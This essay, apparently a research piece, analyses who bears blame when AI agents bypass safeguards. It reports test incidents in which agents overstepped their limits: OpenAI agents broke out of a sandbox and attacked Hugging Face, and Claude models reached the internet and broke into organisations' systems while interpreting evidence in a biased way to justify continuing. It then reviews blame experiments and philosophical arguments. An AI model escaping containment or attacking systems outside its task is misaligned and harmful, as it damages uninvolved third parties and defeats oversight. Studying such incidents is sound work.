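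The contrast between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents is fair as an account of how they left their tests, because using a connection that happens to work shows less determination than breaking through a test's isolation. Anthropic had also given its models false information, which might explain why they mistook real companies for part of the test, while OpenAI's agents had not been misled in this way.

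However, the open path gave the Claude models access only to the internet. To get into the organisations' systems, they had to defeat further protections, though some were weak and others were missing. In a third test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

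| Test | How the agents reached the internet | What they did there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Bypass | Broke into Hugging Face and misused other systems |
| Anthropic's | Open path | Broke into three organisations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's | Granted permission | Took unauthorised actions |

Anthropic's distinction concerns the middle column. The cases look much more alike in the last column, which is what an organisation that lost data would complain about. It would have little reason to care how the agent got out of someone else's lab.

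Anthropic had an interest in attributing what happened to an operational failure, because it sells Claude and a badly configured test is easier to fix than a model that behaves recklessly. The comparison also made Anthropic look better than a direct competitor, which had made an embarrassing announcement nine days earlier. But the operational explanation still faults people at Anthropic and Irregular for not checking whether a supposedly sealed test was sealed, which is a more ordinary kind of carelessness than failing to find an unknown flaw in someone else's software.

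Anthropic also wrote that, although many factors contributed, it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility "were ours alone". Anthropic was accepting the duty to repair, which is role responsibility, but not all the blame.

### Anthropic changes its mind

The operational explanation lasted about six weeks, until Anthropic published a longer assessment in September. It concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

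It had also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after failing to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The evidence against Mythos 5 comes from experiments as well as its transcript. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

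Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its planned route.

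These replays suggest that Anthropic's false assurance explains less than it seemed to in July, because the model often went ahead even when it suspected the assurance was false. The replays are an imperfect guide, since each began partway through a run that was already going wrong, and other AI models did much of the scoring.

The assessment also withdrew the most reassuring part of the July account, that the newest model had stopped by itself. In most replays, that model continued its attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7's behaviour looks somewhat better than it first did. The model knew that the company was real but assumed that it was within the exercise's scope, and when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It seems to have misjudged what it was permitted to do and hardly tried to check.

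A further experiment shows how the operational and alignment faults combined. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The testers should therefore have included such an instruction, but better instructions won't fully fix a model that often fails to follow them three steps later.

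The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still places the main problem in the supply chain for tests, because the same partner had built all four. That explains why the connections were open, but not what the models did with them. The British test, where internet access was intentional, also suggests that misconfiguration was not the only problem. OpenAI considered its own incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. By September, both companies were describing faults in alignment and security, although OpenAI's agents had defeated a barrier to reach the internet and Anthropic's had found an open path.

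### Who answers when there is no outside user?

OpenAI chose the task, trained the models, built the sandbox and removed the safeguards. Anthropic did much the same, except that Irregular built the tests. Others contributed to the incidents, such as the makers of software with unknown flaws, but nobody outside these companies had asked an agent to do anything.

If OpenAI had mistakenly left its sandbox connected to the internet and its agents had simply used the connection, Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in. It would still have had OpenAI to complain about, but the complaint would have been that OpenAI failed to check its own network. In the actual case, the natural complaint is that OpenAI trained models that would attack an uninvolved company for a score, and relied on isolation that the models could defeat.

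OpenAI is badly placed to answer the second complaint by saying that nobody knew of the flaw. Its staff had seen agents get onto the internet in May, and it restarted the tests on 7 July after agents had taken over the package service. It had reason to expect the agents to look for another flaw, even if it didn't know which one they would find. California, which has since sued the company, alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

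Whether an agent bypassed a barrier or found an open path matters more to a test partner. Irregular is responsible for a connection that should not have been there, although Anthropic could also have checked for it. If the tests had been properly sealed and Claude had broken out, Irregular would have had a good defence, and Anthropic would have borne more of the responsibility. As with the gym's missing check, the state of the barrier matters most to whoever was supposed to provide it. OpenAI both provided the barrier and trained the agents, so the same distinction would only move the fault between its departments.

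That overlap also means that neither case can test the intuition about users. OpenAI gave the agents their task, as a user does, so any responsibility the bypass took from it in that role would have shifted to it as the developer.

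## Do people blame the user less when the agent chose the forbidden means?

Neither company's tests involved an outside user, so evidence about how people judge such a user has to come from experiments. A researcher can write two stories that end in the same loss and differ only in what the agent did, give each to different readers, and ask whom they blame. The closest existing work is five online studies by Carro and Lagnado about an AI that hacks a bank.

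### One bank, three requests

In the story, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Versions of the story differ in what the user, Henry Brown, tells the AI. In one, he orders it to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at that bank. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides that hacking is the best way. In a third, he mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI seeks money on its own initiative to increase its influence.

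Carro and Lagnado recruited 50 people in Britain and the United States for the first study and about 160 for each of the others. Each participant read one version and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully or neither. They rated how much each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved, how well each could have foreseen the loss, and how likely it would have been without them.

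The second study compared all three versions. When Brown ordered the hacking, mean blame was 86.7 for him and 47.4 for the AI. When he asked only for money, mean blame was 49.7 for him and 73.7 for the AI. When the AI also chose the goal, the means were almost the same, at 49.4 for him and 73.2 for the AI. Ratings of causation followed the same pattern.

The 37-point fall in the user's blame may mainly show that people blame someone more for ordering a crime than for not ordering one, so it may be weaker support than it looks for the intuition that responsibility shifts away from the user. Brown's own conduct changed between the two versions of the story. In the first, he ordered a crime and the story called him "a malicious user". In the second, he gave no such order and the story did not describe him that way. In terms of the supplier example, the study compared version 1 (the order) with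 something like version 5 (the bypass).

The 49.7 is a lot of blame for someone who asked for nothing illegal, though opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Some readers may have thought it careless to ask a powerful system for fast money without setting any limits, or suspected Brown of not wanting to know how it would get the money. That suspicion has some basis, because in experiments described in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people cheated more when they could give a machine a goal than when they had to give it explicit rules. Over 80% cheated when setting goals. If a vague request also brings less blame, people have another reason to leave the means unstated.

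### Swapped roles, a developer and a divided AI

The third study reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, readers rated his blame at 87.1 and the AI's at 57.3. When it told him only to make money and he decided on his own to hack, the ratings were 93.9 for him and 25.9 for the AI.

Readers blamed a human more than an AI in the same role. A human who gave the vague instruction received a blame score of 49.7, nearly twice that of an AI that gave it. A human who carried out an explicit order received 87.1, compared with 47.4 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. People may therefore blame a user partly because the user is human, whatever the agent does.

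The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version with the order, the developer had learned from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway. In the version with the request for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly. The fifth study left the developer out and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out.

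| Study | What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| 2 | Asked only for money | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| 4, with a developer | Ordered the hacking | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| 4, with a developer | Asked only for money | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| 5, with a divided AI | Ordered the hacking | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | – |
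| 5, with a divided AI | Asked only for money | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | – |

When the user, Brown, had asked only for money, adding a developer to the scenario lowered his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4, even though he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's rating did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the chain affects how people judge the other humans but not the AI.

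The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than for the main result. The AI's blame also fell, by five points, and the user's did not fall significantly more. The second study also mentioned Brown's political campaign, while the fourth did not. In the first study, which also left out the campaign, the user's blame was 45 for the same request. Compared with that score, the developer's presence lowered the user's blame by about nine points instead of thirteen.

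In the fourth study, the user's blame fell by 51 points between the order and the request for money, while the AI's rose by 19. The developer's rose by 4, which could be chance. This suggests that blame did not simply move from the user to the developer, since the developer's would then have risen far more. But the developer's fault also changed between the two cases. Failing to test a system seems less bad than knowingly releasing a dangerous one, and this difference may have hidden a larger rise.

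Dividing the AI in two lowered the user's blame to 28.2, even though it brought in no new person or company. Readers seem to spread blame over however many culprits a story names. A news report that lists Claude, OpenClaw and the booking software separately might therefore make Andrew Bird look less guilty than one that refers only to "the AI".

### Why readers turned to the AI

Every harm has many necessary conditions, but people pick out one or two of them as the cause, which psychologists call causal selection. People tend to choose events close to the harm over earlier ones. However, the AI carried out the hacking in every version of the second study, and readers still blamed the user more when he had ordered it. The tendency fits the fifth study better, where the tool that carried out the hacking got more blame than the model that planned it.

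People also blame those who break norms. Only the AI did so here, by hacking, since Brown just asked for money. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, tested this in three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Readers blamed whichever had violated a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

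These findings are the best experimental support for the idea that blame shifts between a human and a machine. If people see bypassing a safeguard as a worse violation than using a granted permission, they might blame the agent more and the user less. But the human and the machine in these stories acted independently, so the findings may not apply to a user who gives an agent its task.

Intention is another possible explanation. In the first study, 26% of readers' written explanations referred to intention or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to the breaking of a norm. In the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, which combines several of these factors, people assign blame according to how much control someone had over a harm. The model distinguishes three kinds of control: whether the person acted freely and on purpose, how much the act contributed to the result, and whether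 the person wanted and foresaw that result.

When Brown ordered the hacking, he wanted the result, and the AI seemed to act under his direction. When he asked only for money, he still acted freely but neither wanted the hacking nor foresaw it. The model can also explain why it made no difference whether the AI chose the goal too. Brown didn't control the choice of hacking in either version, so he had little control left to lose.

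In other settings, blame falls more gradually. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* reports an experiment with three levels of AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human's rated responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The stories gave the human less authority at each level, so readers may have been responding to how much control the human still had.

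Carro and Lagnado can't separate these explanations, because the user's intention, the user's breach of a norm and the AI's freedom all changed together. None of the explanations requires the AI to bypass a barrier, either. Suppose the AI had raised the money through a fake charity appeal, sent from an email account Brown had connected for it. It would have chosen an illegal means, acted closest to the harm and broken a serious norm, all while using a permission he had granted. Readers might have excused him just as much.

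### Experiments that leave the blame with a person

Other experiments suggest that people are reluctant to let a machine take the blame for a human. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about a farm manager who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The manager was a human, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Readers thought the act was about equally wrong in each case, but when people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt.

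One explanation Stuart and Kneer offer is that real harm makes people look for a human who is "really" responsible. They asked only about the manager, so their study doesn't identify that person. The study also predates today's agents, and people may now find it easier to see an AI as a culprit.

Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, also asked readers how much they blamed the human in charge. In one story, a robot attacks an elderly neighbour with dementia who has entered its owner's gated backyard. Nobody told the robot to attack, but readers blamed the owner about one point more than the robot on a seven-point scale. When the attacker was an employee, they blamed the employee 1.6 points more than the employer.

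This conflicts with the bank result, where readers blamed the AI more than a user who had not asked for the harm. The difference may arise because Brown used a service that millions of others also used, whereas the robot belonged to its owner. If so, people might be harder on someone like Bird, who ran his own copy of OpenClaw, than on the shopkeeper, who used a software company's assistant.

When it is unclear who made a mistake, people also hold a human more responsible if the human's teammate is an AI than if the teammate is another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about two-member teams at a bank whose loan processing had gone wrong. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the human. This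 was apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous.

That finding could indirectly support the intuition. An agent that breaks through a barrier looks less like a tool following instructions than one that opens a file it is allowed to read. If people hold the human responsible because the AI seems to lack autonomy, they might hold the human less responsible after a bypass. But these studies did not include a bypass, and some readers might instead blame the user for deploying such a dangerous agent.

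### Where the AI's share goes when it cannot be at fault

A court cannot assign fault to an AI system, so a juror who blames one has to assign that fault to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 Americans some basic tests of legal fault and asked them to divide fault as jurors would. Each participant judged two of four cases. In one of the four, which resembles the PocketOS incident, an AI had deleted business data without asking, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

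In either of their cases, 36% of participants assigned the AI any fault. Those who did disagreed about how independently it had acted. One assigned it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35% but wrote that it could do only what the deployer's settings allowed. Participants may have blamed the AI less often than in the bank study because they had learned a legal test, or because assigning percentages forces people to choose between parties.

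Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant reasoned that "its creator should bear the burden" if a machine can't be held accountable. But in 71 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of it to the deployer.

Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party means scaling up the others' percentages. After allowing for that, the user's or victim's share still rose in 26 of 95 allocations. Some of those changes may only reflect inconsistent answers to similar questions. Still, the result counts against assuming that blame placed on an agent will end up with the company behind it. If a user persuades people that the agent was at fault, those people may shift some of the blame back to the user once they learn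 that the agent cannot bear it.

### Authority without a barrier

None of these experiments kept the user's conduct the same while varying whether the agent had permission or had to defeat a barrier. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study of real agent use, comes closer to the question of authority, although it measured trust rather than blame. In the study, 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw.

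The students trusted the agent least when it had to write and send an email to a professor. That was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting, with an average demand for approval of 4.65 out of 5. Students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues describe this as regret that the agent went beyond what the user would have authorised.

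The email task was to send a message, and the agent had an account for sending it and no barrier to get past. People can therefore feel that an agent has overstepped even when it is using a permission it was given, as in Chris Boyd's case. Twenty students are too few to settle much, and feeling that an agent overstepped is not the same as thinking oneself less to blame. But the study gives some reason to expect that any shift in blame starts well before an agent defeats a barrier.

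### The missing experiment

A study could test this directly with the five versions of the supplier example, in which an assistant leaks confidential discounts. Each participant would read one version, and the shopkeeper would act the same way in versions 2 to 5.

Every version would have to include the deployer's instruction to obey marks that make a file off-limits to AI agents. Otherwise, the deployer would seem more careful in version 4 than in version 3. The file in version 5 would need the same mark as in version 4, so that the barrier is the only addition.

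| Versions compared | What changes | What a fall in the shopkeeper's blame would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The shopkeeper no longer orders the leak | People excuse users who did not ask for the harm |
| 2 and 3 | The agent has no permission to open the file | Acting without authority is enough |
| 3 and 4 | The agent disobeys an instruction | Disobedience matters |
| 4 and 5 | The agent defeats a barrier | The bypass itself matters |

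Only a fall in blame for the user between versions 4 and 5 would support the intuition about bypasses. Showing that responsibility moves to the system or its developer would also require a rise in blame for one of them between those versions. Existing results suggest that the largest fall would come between versions 1 and 2, which would not be evidence about safeguards.

Participants should rate the shopkeeper, the assistant, the deployer, the developer and the supplier on separate scales. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (2024), people's responsibility ratings for operators, developers and AI added up to more than 100%. Forcing the ratings to add up to 100% could make blame appear to shift from one party to another when it hasn't.

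The experiment should then ask participants to divide the supplier's $20,000 loss among the people and companies, because their judgments of responsibility may not match how they divide the money. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people rated some advised decision-makers as less responsible than others but punished them equally. The shopkeeper might even have to pay more after a bypass while receiving less blame, because a supplier that locked its file has a better claim to full compensation than one that left it open.

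The study would need a larger sample than the bank studies had. If opinions about the shopkeeper varied as much as those about Brown, it would need about 155 readers per version, or nearly 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall between two versions.

A further variation could show why the barrier matters, if it does. Half of the readers would learn that, in tests, the same assistant bypasses such barriers whenever it encounters one. If this information led them to blame the shopkeeper equally in versions 2 and 5, readers would be reacting to what a bypass reveals about the agent rather than to the bypass itself.

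Some participants should also see versions 2 and 5 side by side. When separate groups each see one version, their ratings can differ even if no one believes the difference is justified. Participants who see both would have to decide whether a lock the shopkeeper never knew about should count in the shopkeeper's favour.

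## Is there a good moral reason to hold the user less responsible after a bypass?

Participants who compared versions 2 and 5 might all excuse the shopkeeper after the bypass and still be wrong. A survey can show how people assign blame, but defending their intuition requires a moral argument. At least four arguments might work, each with one premise about responsibility and one about bypasses.

| Argument | Premise about responsibility | Premise about bypasses |
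|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | Users accept the risks of what they permit, and no others | The user did not permit the bypass |
| Control | People are responsible only for what they control | A user cannot control an act that a barrier should have stopped |
| Displacement | A later deliberate act displaces an earlier one | The bypass is a later deliberate act |
| Disposition | Whoever gives an agent a harmful disposition is responsible for the harm that results | A bypass reveals a disposition that the developer trained |

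In version 2 of the supplier example, the shopkeeper's account had access to the confidential file. In version 5, the assistant got past a barrier to open it. An argument supports the intuition that the user is less responsible after a bypass only if it gives more reason to excuse the shopkeeper in version 5 than in version 2. If it gives equal reason in both, it may still be a good argument about agents in general, but it doesn't show that the bypass reduces the shopkeeper's responsibility.

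### The same request and the same loss

The shopkeeper does and knows the same things in both versions, so any difference in blame would depend on something outside the shopkeeper's control. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in the 1970s. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver's car swerves onto the pavement. People blame the driver for a death if someone is walking there, but for much less if the pavement is empty, although the driving is just as bad.

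Some philosophers think luck affects blame, while others think the two drivers are equally blameworthy and differ only in what they caused. But even someone who thinks luck affects blame in the drivers' case has no obvious reason to think it does here. Only one driver killed somebody, whereas the supplier loses $20,000 in both versions and luck affects only how the loss happens.

The way a harm comes about sometimes affects who is legally responsible for it. *Causation in the Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a stabbing victim who would have survived the wound but drowns when a bridge collapses and the ambulance falls into a river. The attacker probably isn't legally responsible for the drowning, even though the stabbing put the victim in the ambulance. Anyone defending the intuition that a bypass makes the user less responsible has to show that the bypass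 resembles the bridge collapse. The cases still differ in that the attacker is responsible for the stabbing, while the shopkeeper may have done nothing wrong.

Rejecting moral luck would imply that the shopkeeper is equally blameworthy in versions 2 and 5, but it would not settle how blameworthy. People who share the intuition may be too lenient in version 5 or too harsh in version 2. They seem more likely to be too harsh in version 2, because the shopkeeper connected an account for the task, made an ordinary request and knew nothing about the file.

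### Did the user accept only the risks of what they permitted?

The accepted-risk argument fits the practice of blaming the manufacturer when a machine departs from its specification. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the operator accepts responsibility when the machine follows its specification, because the specification lets them predict and so control it. A person who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A bypass looks like the second case. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, describes a similar argument that it seems unfair to hold a commander responsible if an autonomous weapon goes beyond what they authorised.

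The weak point is the claim that people accept only the risks of what they permit. A dog owner who lets a dog off the lead near sheep has not permitted it to chase them, but has accepted the risk that it will. The candle example also depends on what people know about candles. If manufacturers announced that one candle in fifty explodes, anyone who lit one indoors would be accepting that risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their agents breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. A user today therefore has less excuse for being surprised by a bypass than Andrew Bird had in April 2026, when his agent removed a stranger from a gym waitlist. But few ordinary users, such as shopkeepers, read these reports, and the companies had removed some of their usual safeguards for the tests.

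Foreseeability is therefore a better guide than permission. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that test computer systems by attacking them, suggests that a user who delegates authority stays responsible for the agent's foreseeable acts. On this view, responsibility can never pass entirely to the model's provider or the toolmaker unless one of them has hidden something malicious in its product. This rule is reasonable for a professional who uses a hacking agent on a client's network and should expect that it might stray. The same rule applies to a shopkeeper who asks for a report on prices, but the shopkeeper has much less reason to expect a break-in.

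A user who grants permissions carelessly can also deserve more blame than one whose agent breaks through a barrier. Suppose one shopkeeper connects a bank account, an email account and every supplier account to an agent that needs only one of them, without checking what the accounts give it access to, and the agent leaks a file through one of them. Another shopkeeper connects a single account that can only read price lists, and the agent breaks through a barrier to get the same file. The first shopkeeper deserves more blame, even though the agent had permission to open the file. The second would deserve more if they had told the agent to find the discounts by any means necessary.

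The careless shopkeeper might plead ignorance. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes a disagreement among philosophers about when people are to blame for their ignorance. Michael Zimmerman holds that they are to blame only if it resulted from an earlier act they knew to be wrong. On that view, a shopkeeper who knowingly skipped a necessary check is to blame, but one who never thought of checking is not. George Sher holds that people can be to blame if their ignorance comes from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions, which could include a habit of not paying attention. On either view, the fault precedes the agent's work and doesn't depend on whether the agent later meets a barrier.

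### What the user controls

The shopkeeper did not control the assistant in either version. Even in version 2, where it did not break through a barrier, the assistant chose to open the file and put the discounts in the report. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does autonomously. This is true with or without a barrier, so if incomplete control excuses the shopkeeper, it does so in both versions.

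Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, questions whether it excuses anyone. He imagines an autonomous drone with orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, which mistakenly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give that meets two conditions:

- If they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
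- If they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of those situations.

The commander controlled whether the drone would attack anyone, either legitimate targets or the wrong people, and therefore whether anyone faced a risk from it. The commander did not control whether it bombed those particular soldiers, but Himmelreich argues that control over the more general outcome is enough to make the commander partly responsible, even if the drone fails to carry out its command.

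The shopkeeper likewise controlled whether the supplier faced any risk from the assistant. This is a weak form of control, since anyone who posts a parcel controls whether it "either arrives or gets lost". Himmelreich deliberately leaves aside what a person must know to be responsible, which matters most for ordinary users of agents. A commander knows that an armed drone may kill the wrong people, whereas a shopkeeper may think the worst likely result is a bad report.

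As in the gym case, a barrier can count in the user's favour if the user reasonably relied on it. But the excuse comes from what the user believed when making the request. If the shopkeeper had relied on the supplier's login, but it failed that day and the assistant opened the file without bypassing anything, the shopkeeper would have the same excuse.

### Does the agent's choice displace the user's?

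The displacement argument comes from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book on causation in the law. They held that an earlier wrongdoer is normally not criminally responsible after the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" who exploits the situation but isn't acting together with the first. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords relied on their account when it ruled that a man who had supplied a drug did not cause the death of the adult who chose to inject it.

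People do seem to let a second wrongdoer's choice excuse the first. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for the two principles behind Hart and Honoré's account, that people look for causes in abnormal events and in human choices. However, this is evidence about how people select causes, and they could be wrong to excuse the first wrongdoer.

For agents, the argument applies equally to versions 2 and 5. A thief who walks through an unlocked door chooses to steal as freely as one who breaks the lock. In version 2, the assistant chose to send a confidential file to other shops. If an agent's free choice displaces the shopkeeper's responsibility in version 5, it does so in version 2 too.

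It is also unclear why blaming a second person should clear the first. *Novus Actus and Beyond (2021)* discusses a case in which a suspect holds a hostage in front of him and a police officer fires at the suspect and kills the hostage. The officer acts voluntarily and may be liable for negligence, but the suspect is still responsible for the death. The article argues that Hart and Honoré's formula cannot explain results like this, and that a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg is better. Under that test, the more "expectable" the later act was, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. An act can be expectable because it is the sort of thing people do, or because the first person had special information about the second.

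Feinberg's test suits agents better because it doesn't require deciding whether an agent has free will. Under this test, the displacement argument also becomes weaker as evidence about agents accumulates. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI can hardly call another such attack by the same models unexpected. Users who know about a particular agent's record are in a similar position. Negligence law addresses a related question through the doctrine of superseding cause.

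*Causation in the Law* also suggests that people bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do than of what they only give them an opportunity to do. A user gives an agent a reason to act by setting its task, while an unprotected file provides an opportunity. The shopkeeper gave the assistant the same reason in versions 2 and 5, which was a reason to write a report, not to find secret discounts. Bird gave his agent a stronger reason to harm somebody when he asked about moving to the top of a waitlist, ahead of other people.

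The argument also assumes that the agent's choice is free and informed. If it isn't, the agent is more like a mechanism, and the law treats a killing by spring gun as the direct act of the person who set the gun. This is true even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, like a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. So the less an agent resembles a person, the harder it is for the user to say that somebody else did the harm. This removes one excuse, but it doesn't make the shopkeeper as guilty as someone who sets a spring gun to hurt people.

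### What a bypass reveals about the developer

The disposition argument has an advantage over the others because it identifies a company that could be responsible in the user's place. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a way for courts to apply this kind of reasoning. Courts would examine an agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety design as a stand-in for the standard of care. These would be evidence of choices made by the people who developed, deployed or used the agent, and would not make the agent itself a culprit.

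One of Mukherjee and Chang's examples resembles the shopkeeper's case. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang worry that the user, the deployer and the developer could each use the agent's autonomy to avoid responsibility. Their method could help show that a developer had trained an agent to pursue goals aggressively and had given it weak safeguards.

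But a bypass only reveals a disposition the assistant already had. If a car's brakes fail on the first steep hill, the manufacturer was already at fault while the car was on flat roads. Likewise, the developer trained the same assistant in versions 2 and 5, and the lock only gave people a chance to find out what the assistant would do. They have good reason to think worse of the developer after a bypass, but they should then think worse of the developer in version 2 as well. Blaming the developer more doesn't make the shopkeeper any less blameworthy, since blame has no fixed total.

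A single bypass is also limited evidence of a model's disposition, because the same model can respond differently to the same situation. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model went ahead less than half the time. A user whose agent breaks through a barrier may therefore have been unlucky that the model went ahead on that run, as well as that the barrier gave way. The developer's tests, repeated many times, are much better evidence of the model's disposition.

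The disposition may not come from the developer alone. OpenAI's later experiment with ChatGPT's normal setup showed that instructions can make a large difference. Deployers who choose those instructions therefore share responsibility for how an agent behaves, and a user who tells it never to accept a refusal might too.

The argument still gives people at least a reason to look harder at the developer. If a developer says that a user should have known better, the user can point to the bypass as evidence that the developer should have trained the agent better. Looking harder may show that people had blamed the user for the developer's fault.

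### Can the agent deserve some of the blame?

The other three arguments are reasons to hold the user less responsible, but they don't show who should be responsible instead. The agent may seem the obvious candidate, especially if it recognised a restriction and deliberately bypassed it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot deserve blame. He says a morally responsible agent must have commitments, regard its acts as its own, and have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. The model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and selects from them, and he holds that random variation in the selection is no more a choice than a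 seizure is an action. In his view, responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

The conclusion is plausible, but the argument from how models work is less convincing. People have commitments, even though a description of their nerve cells firing would not include them either. Keshet allows that meaningful thoughts could have a physical basis, so he needs to show why a computer's processes could not provide one. His account of training also focuses on text prediction, but developers now use reinforcement learning as well, in which the model makes its own attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Text prediction is therefore an incomplete description of how agents came to behave as they do, though this does not prove that they have commitments.

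Defeating a barrier is evidence of some kind of agency, because the agent usually has to notice the obstacle, look for alternatives and choose one that works. But it doesn't show that the agent understood the barrier as a rule, since a robot vacuum cleaner also finds its way round a chair leg without treating it as a prohibition. Showing that requires evidence that the agent distinguished "this doesn't work" from "I am not allowed to do this". Some of the agents in OpenAI's tests made that distinction in writing.

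An agent may recognise a rule without being able to follow moral reasons. Goetze describes an account by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people have the control that responsibility requires if their conduct comes from psychological mechanisms that are their own and that respond to moral reasons. By that standard, the evidence from the companies' tests is mixed. A few agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face and gave ethical reasons, but most carried on. The refusals are better evidence of moral agency than the bypasses, because an agent that only pursued its goal would have had no reason to stop.

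An agent can also learn to overcome obstacles without learning to judge when to stop. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents they studied could carry out tasks such as sending emails and managing files, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. An agent that can overcome obstacles might get past a barrier because it lacks the judgement to stop.

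Himmelreich's concept of a "merely minimal agent" fits such cases. A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, make decisions and act, but cannot be morally responsible. It decides only in the sense that a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. If today's AI agents are merely minimal agents, one can really decide to bypass a safeguard without anyone having done wrong.

Blaming the agent would also achieve little. Goetze compares it to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. People blame one another partly to make wrongdoers recognise what they did and do better, and he argues that a machine cannot feel bad about a wrong. An agent's behaviour can improve after a failure, but the developer normally has to retrain it, and blame is no substitute for that.

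### Is anyone left to blame?

If the agent cannot deserve blame, and the user and the developer each have a good excuse, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias introduced the term for machines that keep learning while they are in use. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has to learn by trial and error, so its manufacturer cannot predict every mistake. Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines and unjust to blame people for things they could not control.

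However, he noted that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That exception could apply to many bypasses by AI agents, because a developer that cannot predict which barrier an agent will bypass may still know from its tests that the agent sometimes bypasses barriers.

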